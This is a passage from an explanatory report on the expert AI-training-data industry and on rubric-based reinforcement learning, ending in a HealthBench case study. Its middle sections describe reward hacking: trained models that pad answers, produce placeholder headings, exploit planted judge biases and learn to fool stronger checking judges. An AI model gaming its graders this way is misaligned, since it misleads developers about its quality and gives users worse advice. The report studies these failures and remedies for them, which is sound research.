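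That works out at about $133 per contractor per day. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives Mercor's reported average rate in October as $110 an hour, so the typical contractor would do little more than an hour of paid work a day. The two figures are from different months, but other reports also suggest part-time work. Bloomberg Law mentions a San Francisco paediatrician who spends 10 hours a week on this work.

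In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. In the announcement, Foody wrote of more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If about 30,000 people work in a given week, they are less than 1% of that total, so the five million presumably includes everyone who has joined.

The other large vendors are harder to compare because each publishes different figures. Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes interview with its founder that Huang and Wang cite. Meta invested in Scale AI in 2025 at a valuation of more than $29 billion, and Scale claims to have more than 700,000 graduates available. Dzieza counts only about half a dozen AI companies that buy this data in bulk. Their contracts are worth tens of millions of dollars, so losing one customer can hurt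 a vendor badly.

China's market is six months to a year behind. UniPat, which was less than a year old, was reportedly discussing a $2.5 billion valuation in September 2026. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to sell to Chinese developers. Mercor, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, estimates that the leading laboratories have obtained 2% to 5% of the data they need.

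### Generalists and specialists at xAI

Outsiders can rarely see a developer replace generalists with specialists, because vendors employ the workers. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is an exception because it has hired many of its trainers itself. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which relayed a Business Insider report. The company was cutting its generalist tutors and planned to increase its number of specialists tenfold.

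By March 2026, xAI was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts who could teach Grok about subjects such as distressed debt, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reports. It also wanted accountants, scientists and comedians. In June, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that the company had paused this hiring and called the pause a potential shift in how xAI develops its technology.

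The layoffs are good evidence that at least one developer, xAI, thought specialists were a better use of its money. The pause doesn't show that it changed its mind, because it may have had enough data for the time being or may have decided to buy from vendors as its rivals do.

### What the work pays

The highest advertised rates attract most of the attention. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters have offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed-matter physicists and $120 to software engineers. Surge AI has gone as high as $1,000 an hour for start-up chief executives.

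Most work pays much less. The job board AITraining.jobs collects advertisements from dozens of platforms, and on 5 December 2026 its home page listed a median of $50 an hour and typical pay of $35 to $150. These figures include transcription and other work that requires no professional background. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives the median rates on the best- and worst-paying platforms in each field for the four weeks to 4 December.

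| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Platforms recruit in different countries, which explains part of the pay gap. But among law, medicine and finance jobs open to Americans, median pay is still $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The work probably differs too, since a platform may list both a law firm partner and a recent graduate under "law". A developer that buys "lawyers' data" could be getting the judgment of either.

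Advertised rates also don't show what people earn. They apply only to hours worked, and EconoTimes points out that the listings don't establish how regularly contractors can get work. Some do well. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Professionals hired through these platforms also don't always do professional work. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her 50s, joined about 5,000 people who were labelling Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor ended that project in November 2025 and invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour.

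### How working conditions can affect the data

Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to at Mercor had seen demands rise while time limits and pay fell. Katya's third project was almost identical to her first, but it also required her to stump the model, allowed no extra time and paid $8 an hour less. This happens partly because when a developer changes its instructions, tasks take longer than the vendor allowed for in its price, and the vendor either cuts pay or hurries the workers.

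In the clearest case of damage to the data, a retail expert was trying to write requests for inventory dashboards that models would fail. Her time limit per task dropped from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder for them, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

All the data companies forbid experts from submitting chatbot-written work, and their employees describe a constant struggle to keep it out. One reason they give is *model collapse*, the gradual decline in quality when models train on the output of other models. That can't be the only reason, because developers routinely and deliberately train on model-written text, as Microsoft AI did when it merged its specialist models. The more direct problem is that a developer who pays for, say, a retailer's knowledge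 of what goes wrong with stock gets a chatbot's guess instead. The developer may not notice, because the expert has taken care to hide the substitution.

Other workers broke the rules by working unpaid. Chris, who used to develop reality television, turned off the tracker while he read instructions and whenever he ran over the time limit. This may well have made his work better, but the vendor's records would understate how long careful work takes, making the next time limit more likely to be too short.

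Rushing can make the criteria worse even when everyone follows the rules. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers raced to claim them before they ran out, sometimes late in the evening. Those conditions encourage a lawyer to write the first criteria that come to mind. She might not think of a rare but serious pitfall for tenants until the next morning, when somebody else has the task.

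Secrecy can leave specialists unsure whom they are writing for. Workers usually know the project only by a codename, and if they discover who the client is, their contracts forbid them to tell even their colleagues. The lawyer may not learn whether her answer is meant for tenants or for other lawyers, although a good answer for one could be a bad answer for the other. Clear guidance is also hard to get. Workers complained of contradictory instructions from inexperienced managers, and one who asked for guidance received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and advice to use their own judgment. Two equally good lawyers could therefore write quite different rubrics because they guessed differently about whose needs count.

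Pay and job insecurity also affect who stays. Katya decided $16 an hour wasn't worth it and applied for a job in a coffee shop. A radiologist with a secure job can stop whenever the work becomes unpleasant, while people who can't find other work are more likely to carry on. They may be just as skilled, but a vendor that keeps cutting rates will tend to lose the specialists who can earn the most elsewhere.

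This evidence is about working conditions, and we can mostly only infer how they affect the data. Dzieza's interviews show that these things happen but not how often, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk to a journalist. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, also lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the workers' problems. Neither source measures whether hurried experts write worse rubrics. They probably do, but a developer that tests each batch might catch some of the flaws.

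Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the work is contracted by the project and can be extended, paused or ended at any time as the client's needs change. In her view, many of the complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. Her description of the contracts is fair, but it leaves out the shrinking time limits. A senior employee at another large data company put more of the blame on the laboratories, which tell vendors so little that a purchase can fall through and leave a thousand trained people without work.

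In the six months to March 2026, contractors filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor, arguing that it controls them so closely that it should treat them as employees. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. A leak of four terabytes of data from Mercor in 2026 led to another class action and prompted Meta to suspend its work with the company, according to Huang and Wang.

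## How a rubric becomes a training reward

A developer can use a rubric to train a model on messages such as a user's report that their chest feels tight after exercise. The process is much like training with a reward model, except that the score comes from a language model acting as a judge. The model being trained writes several answers to each message, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores each one against the rubric. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The physician who wrote the rubric usually takes no part in this loop, so her knowledge can shape the model only through her criteria and their weights.

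### From marks to a number

The judge usually gives a yes or no for each criterion. Shan and Shao write the reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

Here x is the user's request, y is the model's answer, c_k is one of the criteria and w_k is its weight. The judge's mark, s, is 1 if the criterion describes the answer correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Σ means a sum over all the criteria. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight.

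A rubric may have five criteria or fifty, so the program usually divides the sum by the highest possible score, which is the total of the positive weights. A perfect answer then earns 1 on any rubric. An answer with enough faults could score below 0. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that counts a negative score as 0.

The developer can also show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single mark from 1 to 10. The judge can then give one serious fault more weight than several small merits, which a fixed sum may not allow. But the developer no longer sees which criterion lowered the mark.

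### Four answers about chest tightness

Suppose the physician's rubric has four criteria. An answer earns 10 points for saying when to seek urgent care, 5 for asking how long the tightness lasts and 3 for using plain words. It loses 8 if it asserts a diagnosis. The most it can earn is 18. The model writes four answers:

| Answer | Urgent care (+10) | Asks how long (+5) | Plain words (+3) | Asserts diagnosis (−8) | Points | Reward | Advantage |
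|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes | 5 | 0.28 | −1.24 |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | 15 | 0.83 | +0.67 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | 18 | 1.00 | +1.24 |
| D | no | yes | yes | no | 8 | 0.44 | −0.67 |

The last column comes from *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the training algorithm in most of this research. GRPO compares each answer only with the others that the model wrote for the same request:

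advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The rewards average 0.64, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 0.29. The update makes the tokens in B and C more likely and those in A and D less likely, with the strongest push for C and against A.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the sentences that earned the points get no more credit than the rest. Adding up the advantages of the answers that share a feature roughly shows what the model learns from this group. The sum is +1.24 for asking how long the tightness lasts, +0.67 for advice on urgent care, and −1.24 for asserting a diagnosis. For plain wording it is −0.67, even though the rubric rewards it, because two of the three plainly worded answers were poor for other reasons. Such accidents tend to cancel out over many answers, which is one reason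 to sample 16 instead of four.

The developer would have learned much less from a single comparison. Raters would prefer C to either A or B, and the two verdicts would look the same in the data, even though B only needed plainer words and A gave the user a diagnosis. With a rubric, a developer who decides to give urgent care more weight can also rescore old answers without hiring anyone. GRPO doesn't require a rubric, however, because it also works with a reward model's scores.

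### Learning from near misses

If all four answers had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. This happens easily when the reward is all or nothing. If the developer rewarded only answers that satisfied the whole rubric, C would get 1 and the others 0, so training would treat B, which fell three points short, the same as A. If C had also fallen short, all four rewards would be 0.

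Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that a model with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt will fail all eight attempts in a group 43% of the time. A group in which every attempt passes is just as useless for training, which helps explain why developers pay for tasks that stump the model.

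Researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether a rewrite kept the names in the question. They also checked the judge's scores against the experts' grades. The reward combined this rubric score with an automatic measure of how well the search worked.

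With a pass-or-fail search reward, only 6.5% of groups contained any difference to learn from. A graded search reward raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%. The rubric added little variety, but it improved the results. With the graded search reward alone, the answer appeared in the top three documents for 71.9% of questions, no better than with the original questions. Adding the rubric raised this to as much as 74.0%.

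Bansal and colleagues emphasise a gain of six points over the pass-or-fail reward, but that reward had made the search worse than it was without rewriting. The two-point gain over the original questions is a fairer measure. The test used a public collection of general questions, not Vanguard's own documents. It shows that about 100 expert grades can guide a long training run, but it hardly tests whether financial expertise caused the gain.

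### Evidence that training on rubrics works

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. OpenAI models used these to write rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria each. During training, the Qwen model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, judged them.

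The researchers tried both the weighted sum and the single overall mark as rewards. For comparison, they also trained models with rewards based on a fixed list of four general criteria, an overall mark given without a rubric, and an overall mark for how well an answer compared with the reference. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physicians' scoring criteria, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

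The single overall mark, given with the rubric in view, worked best. It beat the mark without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. Its lead over the mark based on a reference answer was small but consistent. The four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question because they missed its specific requirements.

The science result is smaller but more convincing, because multiple-choice questions have known answers. GPT-4o-mini judged the HealthBench answers in both training and testing, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from answers that happen to suit GPT-4o-mini.

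A further experiment compared rubrics from different sources. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, which it learned to imitate | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
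| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the human-written ones when the model that wrote them could see a reference answer, but the score fell by 3.9 points when it couldn't. Expert knowledge therefore seems to help, but a rubric isn't the only way to supply it. Scale AI sells experts' work, so it had no commercial reason to prefer this result.

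Imitating expert answers came last in one experiment but beat rubric training on HealthBench in another. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 35.1 on HealthBench after imitating answers from a rubric dataset, and 31.9 after training on rubrics with the weighted sum. But imitation made the model worse at GPQA-Diamond, while rubric training made it better. Which method works better probably depends on the quality of the answers and on what the developer tests.

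Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model on 402 requests with detailed instructions, each with about seven criteria that experts had curated. They paid about $12 for the judging. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. On 81 requests not used in training, the score rose from 0.756 to a peak of 0.795, and the number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30.

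This is weak evidence of a real gain. The researchers chose the best of ten saved versions using the same 81 requests on which they reported the improvement. When they generated new answers and used a different judge, the gain shrank to 0.023, small enough to be due to chance. The later fall looks more like unstable training than a model exploiting its rubric, because exploitation normally pushes the training score up.

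### Faults that the rubric doesn't mention

An answer about chest tightness could earn all 18 points and still recommend an unnecessary heart scan, because the rubric has no criterion against it. When a model earns a higher reward without giving better answers, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge. They then had three leading models compare its answers with its answers from before training. The three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but chose the original answers on 78.4% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

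The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so poor judging of the criteria probably doesn't explain the reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the criteria are at fault. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

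Language models wrote those rubrics. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the shares are 76.1% and 22.5%. This difference may make physicians' rubrics harder to exploit, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test that by training on both kinds.

### Cheap points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. After training on medical rubrics, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. These criteria measure whether an answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria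 for the case.

When the reward is a sum of points, minor points can make up for a major omission. Suppose the chest-tightness rubric also gave 3 points each for mentioning hydration, warming up, sleep and stress, which would raise the maximum to 30. An answer with all four tips, plain words and the question about duration would earn 20 points without saying when to seek urgent care. Answer B, which says when, would earn 15. The tips are also much easier for a model to produce than a sound medical decision.

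The researchers measured this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, similar to the change of about one point that rewording alone could cause.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer satisfies the whole group. In the enlarged example, the three medical criteria could form one group worth 23 points (10 + 5 + 8), and plain words and the tips could form another worth 15. The answer full of tips then fails the medical group and earns 15 of 38 points, or 0.39, while B fails the other group and earns 23 of 38, or 0.61.

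Grouping the criteria in this way, without rewording them, raised the score on the physicians' separate criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Asking the judge for one overall mark raised it to 36.7, which fits the earlier finding that an overall mark works better than a sum. The researchers' full method also adds a *failure clause* to each group, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. This method scored 36.8. All three scores were far below the untrained model's 54.1, although that model's cautious answers also left out much of what the ordinary criteria required.

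The trained model wrote about four times as much as before, but the added length seems to be mostly a symptom of the problem. When the researchers limited the model's answers and made them 42% shorter, the score rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. Rubric training also doesn't always produce long answers. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, the answers to the 81 test requests became a third shorter while their scores improved.

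Judges may still be poor at noticing excess length. In a separate test of 100 artificial conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge caught 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

### Double counting and arbitrary weights

A rubric can also reward the same thing twice. *Rubrics as Rewards* includes such a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with too much acid in the blood. One criterion requires the answer to apply a formula, and another requires it to show the same multiplication step by step. Under the experiment's weights, the calculation earns 1.7 points, while recommending a safe dose earns 1.0. The calculation is less important than the safe dose, because the formula gives 780 units and the safe dose for the first four hours is about 150.

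There is also no obvious way to choose the weights. In the original chest-tightness example, D beats A by 8 points to 5, although A gives the urgent-care advice and D doesn't. If the physician had set the penalty for a diagnosis at 4 instead of 8, A would have won 9 to 8. Both penalties seem defensible, but they train the model toward different responses.

Careful weighting has made less difference in experiments than one might expect. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing the labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score. But language models had chosen those labels and pitfalls. The researchers suspect the pitfalls were too vague to help, so pitfalls written by an expert might have done better.

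### Mistakes by the judge

The best judge models are about as reliable as careful people when the criteria are clear. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases in which people had decided whether a model's work met a criterion. They measured judges' accuracy separately on criteria the work met and criteria it failed, then averaged the two. The best model scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding work, while people scored 94.5% and 90.5%. The researchers had removed criteria that were ambiguous or depended on taste, so judge models would probably do worse on many real rubrics.

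Developers also have a strong reason to use cheaper judges. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* estimates that judging answers to 1,000 HealthBench tasks costs $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google.

The direction of a judge's mistakes matters as much as their number. When a judge rejects a good answer, the model misses a chance to learn, but when it accepts a bad one, the model learns to write more like it. Judges mostly make the second mistake. One judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) marked as present 10.4% of the elements that were missing from answers, but marked as missing only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so a model in training could do well by finding those lines.

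Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and measured the share that three leading models all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

The judge made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers: it accepted part of a criterion as the whole, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted something merely related. In the chest-tightness example, a judge might credit "see a doctor if you're worried" as saying when to seek urgent care. If that sentence earns 10 points, training on the reward does little to teach the model the warning signs.

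In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with Claude Sonnet 4.6's during a similar run on medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score dropped 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the trained model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the wording of criteria such as "well-organized" but not their intent.

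*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* seems at first to contradict these findings. It reports training Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with up to 12 different judges, and Gemma 4 26B came within about one point of the best judge on average. But a judge's agreement with leading models didn't reliably predict how well it would train a model. On the harder medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the leading models about equally well, yet Qwen3 8B got worse when it was trained with itself as the judge.

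The results are compatible if a judge's average accuracy matters less than whether a model can learn to exploit its mistakes during training. A cheap judge can work well if its mistakes are scattered, but a single easily exploited weakness can ruin a training run. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted biases in judges. The models in training exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. The tests in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also relied on rubrics, so they would have missed faults that the rubrics didn't mention.

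### Attempts to limit exploitation

Some remedies concern the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) shows that changing the judge changes the trained model even when the rubric stays the same. Its method uses several judges and makes their disagreement part of the training signal. Several judges are less likely to share one weakness, but using a panel may not be enough. *Checking the Checkers* describes models trained with judges that reason before they mark. These models also learned to fool the stronger judge that was supposed to catch them.

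Other researchers change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the model's errors. A physician writes her rubric before she has seen what the trained model will do, and revising it during training addresses this basic limit. But if another model makes the revisions, somebody should check that the criteria still mean what she intended.

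Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the rubric as written but randomly drop 30–50% of its criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a question. Adding a heading to satisfy "well-organized" then earns points only some of the time. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect, because if two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 75% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which worked better. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse than no remedy, possibly because it rewarded what the model was learning to exploit.

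Dropping half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. But the peak score on medical questions hardly changed, at 31.5% compared with 31.2%. Stopping the ordinary run near step 240 would have produced a model that did almost as well on medical questions.

To stop training at the right time, a developer needs a warning that doesn't come from the training judge. An expensive judge can provide one if used only occasionally. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the three leading models' scores. The weak judges' scores were still at or near their highest when training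 ended, so they gave no warning.

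## A case worked through: physicians' rubrics for health answers

HealthBench is the most complete public example of rubrics that experts have written for a leading AI developer. OpenAI published it in May 2025 as an evaluation of finished models. Other researchers have since trained models on it, but leading developers rarely publish the rubrics they use for training. HealthBench is therefore good evidence of how physicians write criteria, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT.

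### The physicians and the conversations

According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics. That averages only four or five physicians per country. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of about the same size that covers 49 languages. OpenAI says in its announcements that the physicians are licensed, but not how it chose them.

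The physicians also helped create the 5,000 conversations. Language models wrote most of them from situations the physicians listed, and OpenAI then filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that other conversations came from people who were trying to make a model fail. Real patients' messages would have been more realistic, but HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care* quotes Karan Singhal of OpenAI as saying that the company had to balance privacy against the benefits of releasing the data.

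Global health is the largest of the seven themes, with 1,098 conversations, and includes adapting advice to local guidelines. Another 1,070 conversations test how a model responds under uncertainty, and 482 test whether it refers emergencies to medical care, according to *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025).

### Criteria and points

Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another subtracts 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. In the 3,474 conversations they scored, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

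GPT-4.1 is the standard judge and marks one criterion at a time. An answer's score is its points divided by the total positive points available, as in the chest-tightness example. A model's overall score is its average across conversations, with a negative average counted as 0.

Most criteria apply to a single conversation. The exceptions are 34 *consensus criteria*, which cover important behaviour such as emergency referrals. OpenAI defined these in advance, and several physicians validated them. They appear in 3,671 of the conversations.

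Models score much higher on the consensus criteria than on HealthBench as a whole. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the whole benchmark and 88.7% on the consensus criteria alone, while the "thinking" version of GPT-5 scored 67.2% and 95.7%. GPT-4o already did most of what several physicians had agreed on, so most of the later improvement must have come on criteria written for one conversation. Those criteria may be more demanding, but they are also the most likely to reflect a single physician's view.

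### One rubric in detail

In one HealthBench conversation, a woman with postpartum depression is breastfeeding and taking sertraline, an antidepressant. She asks when to take her dose so that she feels less groggy, and whether anything else would help her keep going. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, published part of the rubric after adapting 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. Five of its 21 criteria concern her medication and caffeine:

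| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Raises the possibility of splitting or skipping a dose if fatigue builds up | +7 |
| Recommends a specific change to her doses without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first | −10 |
| Suggests that changes to the schedule always require seeing a healthcare provider first | −8 |
| Suggests caffeine to counteract drowsiness | +5 |
| Recommends more caffeine while breastfeeding | −9 |

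Advice to skip a dose when she is tired earns 7 points and loses 10, for a total of −3. Advice never to change the schedule without seeing her doctor loses 8, so the riskier advice scores higher. An answer that says splitting the dose might help and that she should ask her psychiatrist first earns 7 points, unless the judge thinks it means she must always ask, in which case the total is −1. Advice to drink more coffee earns 5 and loses 9, for a total of −4.

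Hisada and colleagues chose this rubric to illustrate a defect, so it isn't typical. The contradictions arose because nobody had reconciled the criteria that several physicians contributed. Each view is understandable on its own, since one physician may have worried about patients adjusting antidepressants themselves, and another about an exhausted mother waiting weeks for an appointment. Training on the combined rubric would teach the model neither view.

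The Japanese physicians settled both disputes. They changed the score for splitting or skipping a dose from 7 points to −10, because patients who stop an antidepressant on their own risk withdrawal and relapse. For caffeine, they added a limit of 200–300 mg a day, or two to three cups of coffee, an amount that has little effect on breast milk.

### Agreement between physicians, and with the judge

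Physicians also marked models' answers against the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, this agreement is therefore only about 0.36 (kappa), which is rather low for criteria that several physicians had already validated. Differences in how strict the physicians were explain only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Most of the variation depended on the particular case or on chance, so removing a few unusually harsh graders would hardly improve agreement.

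GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Agnoli and colleagues checked this on 3,000 graded examples using macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Macro-F1 was 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and 0.681 between physicians. This supports using GPT-4.1 as a grader in place of another physician, but it doesn't show that either is right when they differ.

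Hisada and colleagues came closer to testing that. Two physicians marked each answer separately, and a group that included physicians then settled their disagreements. The best judge, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.851 against the settled verdicts on a similar measure. The two physicians scored only 0.756 against each other, but this does not show that the judge was better than a physician, because they scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same settled verdicts. That last comparison favours the physicians, since the settled verdicts started from theirs.

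### Physicians' own answers

OpenAI also asked physicians to answer HealthBench questions themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the answers they wrote without AI scored lowest. Physicians who could edit answers from models available in September 2024 improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians.

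Physicians do badly on HealthBench, a test that physicians wrote, probably partly because their answers are short. Most of its criteria give points for something that an answer includes, and a physician typing a reply is unlikely to cover a dozen of them. Short answers can lose many points for completeness. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, averaged 283 words and earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness.

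A later comparison is harder to explain by length alone. For OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, physicians answered health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared the first group's answers with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model ChatGPT offered to free users, above the physicians on accuracy as well as completeness and communication, and found that it missed fewer warning signs.

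OpenAI designed this test and sells the model, and physicians' feedback had already helped shape its answers. GPT-5.5 Instant may have learned partly what physicians like in a written answer, which is not quite the same as what helps a patient. Trials with members of the public test what helps patients more directly. Still, if a panel of physicians prefers the model's answers to other physicians' answers, a developer has little reason to pay physicians for ordinary demonstrations. It has more reason to ask them what is wrong with the model's answers, which is how OpenAI now describes much of their work.

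### Opinions or guidelines

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of the strongest clinical evidence. They warn that this could build regional biases and individual physicians' quirks into models. They expect the problem to be worst in poorer countries, partly because HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases. They propose linking each criterion to a clinical practice guideline and giving more weight to better-supported recommendations, using ratings from GRADE, a system for grading medical evidence. Local circumstances could override a guideline, and criteria would change when the guidelines were updated.

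*GAPS* (2025) raises a similar objection and adds that physicians set HealthBench's weights without explaining why one point matters more than another. Its own system generates rubrics automatically from guidelines.

The caffeine dispute supports the critics, because two physicians had given opposite instructions and a figure in milligrams settled the matter better than either opinion. But medical errors may be less common than the criticism suggests. Hisada and colleagues count only about 20 of the 1,022 criteria in the Japanese version (about 2%) as correcting a medical problem in the original. Reviewers may have missed other problems.

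A careful second reader could have caught three other defects without consulting a guideline, because they had nothing to do with evidence. One criterion deducted 8 points for telling someone how to prepare for an ambulance's arrival, which is good advice. Another broke off mid-sentence. A third awarded 10 points for "incorrectly" stating that an unknown herbal mixture can't definitely cure migraines, although the statement is correct.

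Rubrics can also draw on both physicians and guidelines. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven specialists at Chinese hospitals wrote the criteria, and three other clinicians checked the evidence for them. The wording had to match the strength of the evidence, so the specialists could not describe a result as "diagnostic of" a disease if the evidence supported only "suggestive of". This seems a better remedy than leaving physicians out, because someone still has to decide which guideline applies to the person asking.

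### When the right answer depends on the country

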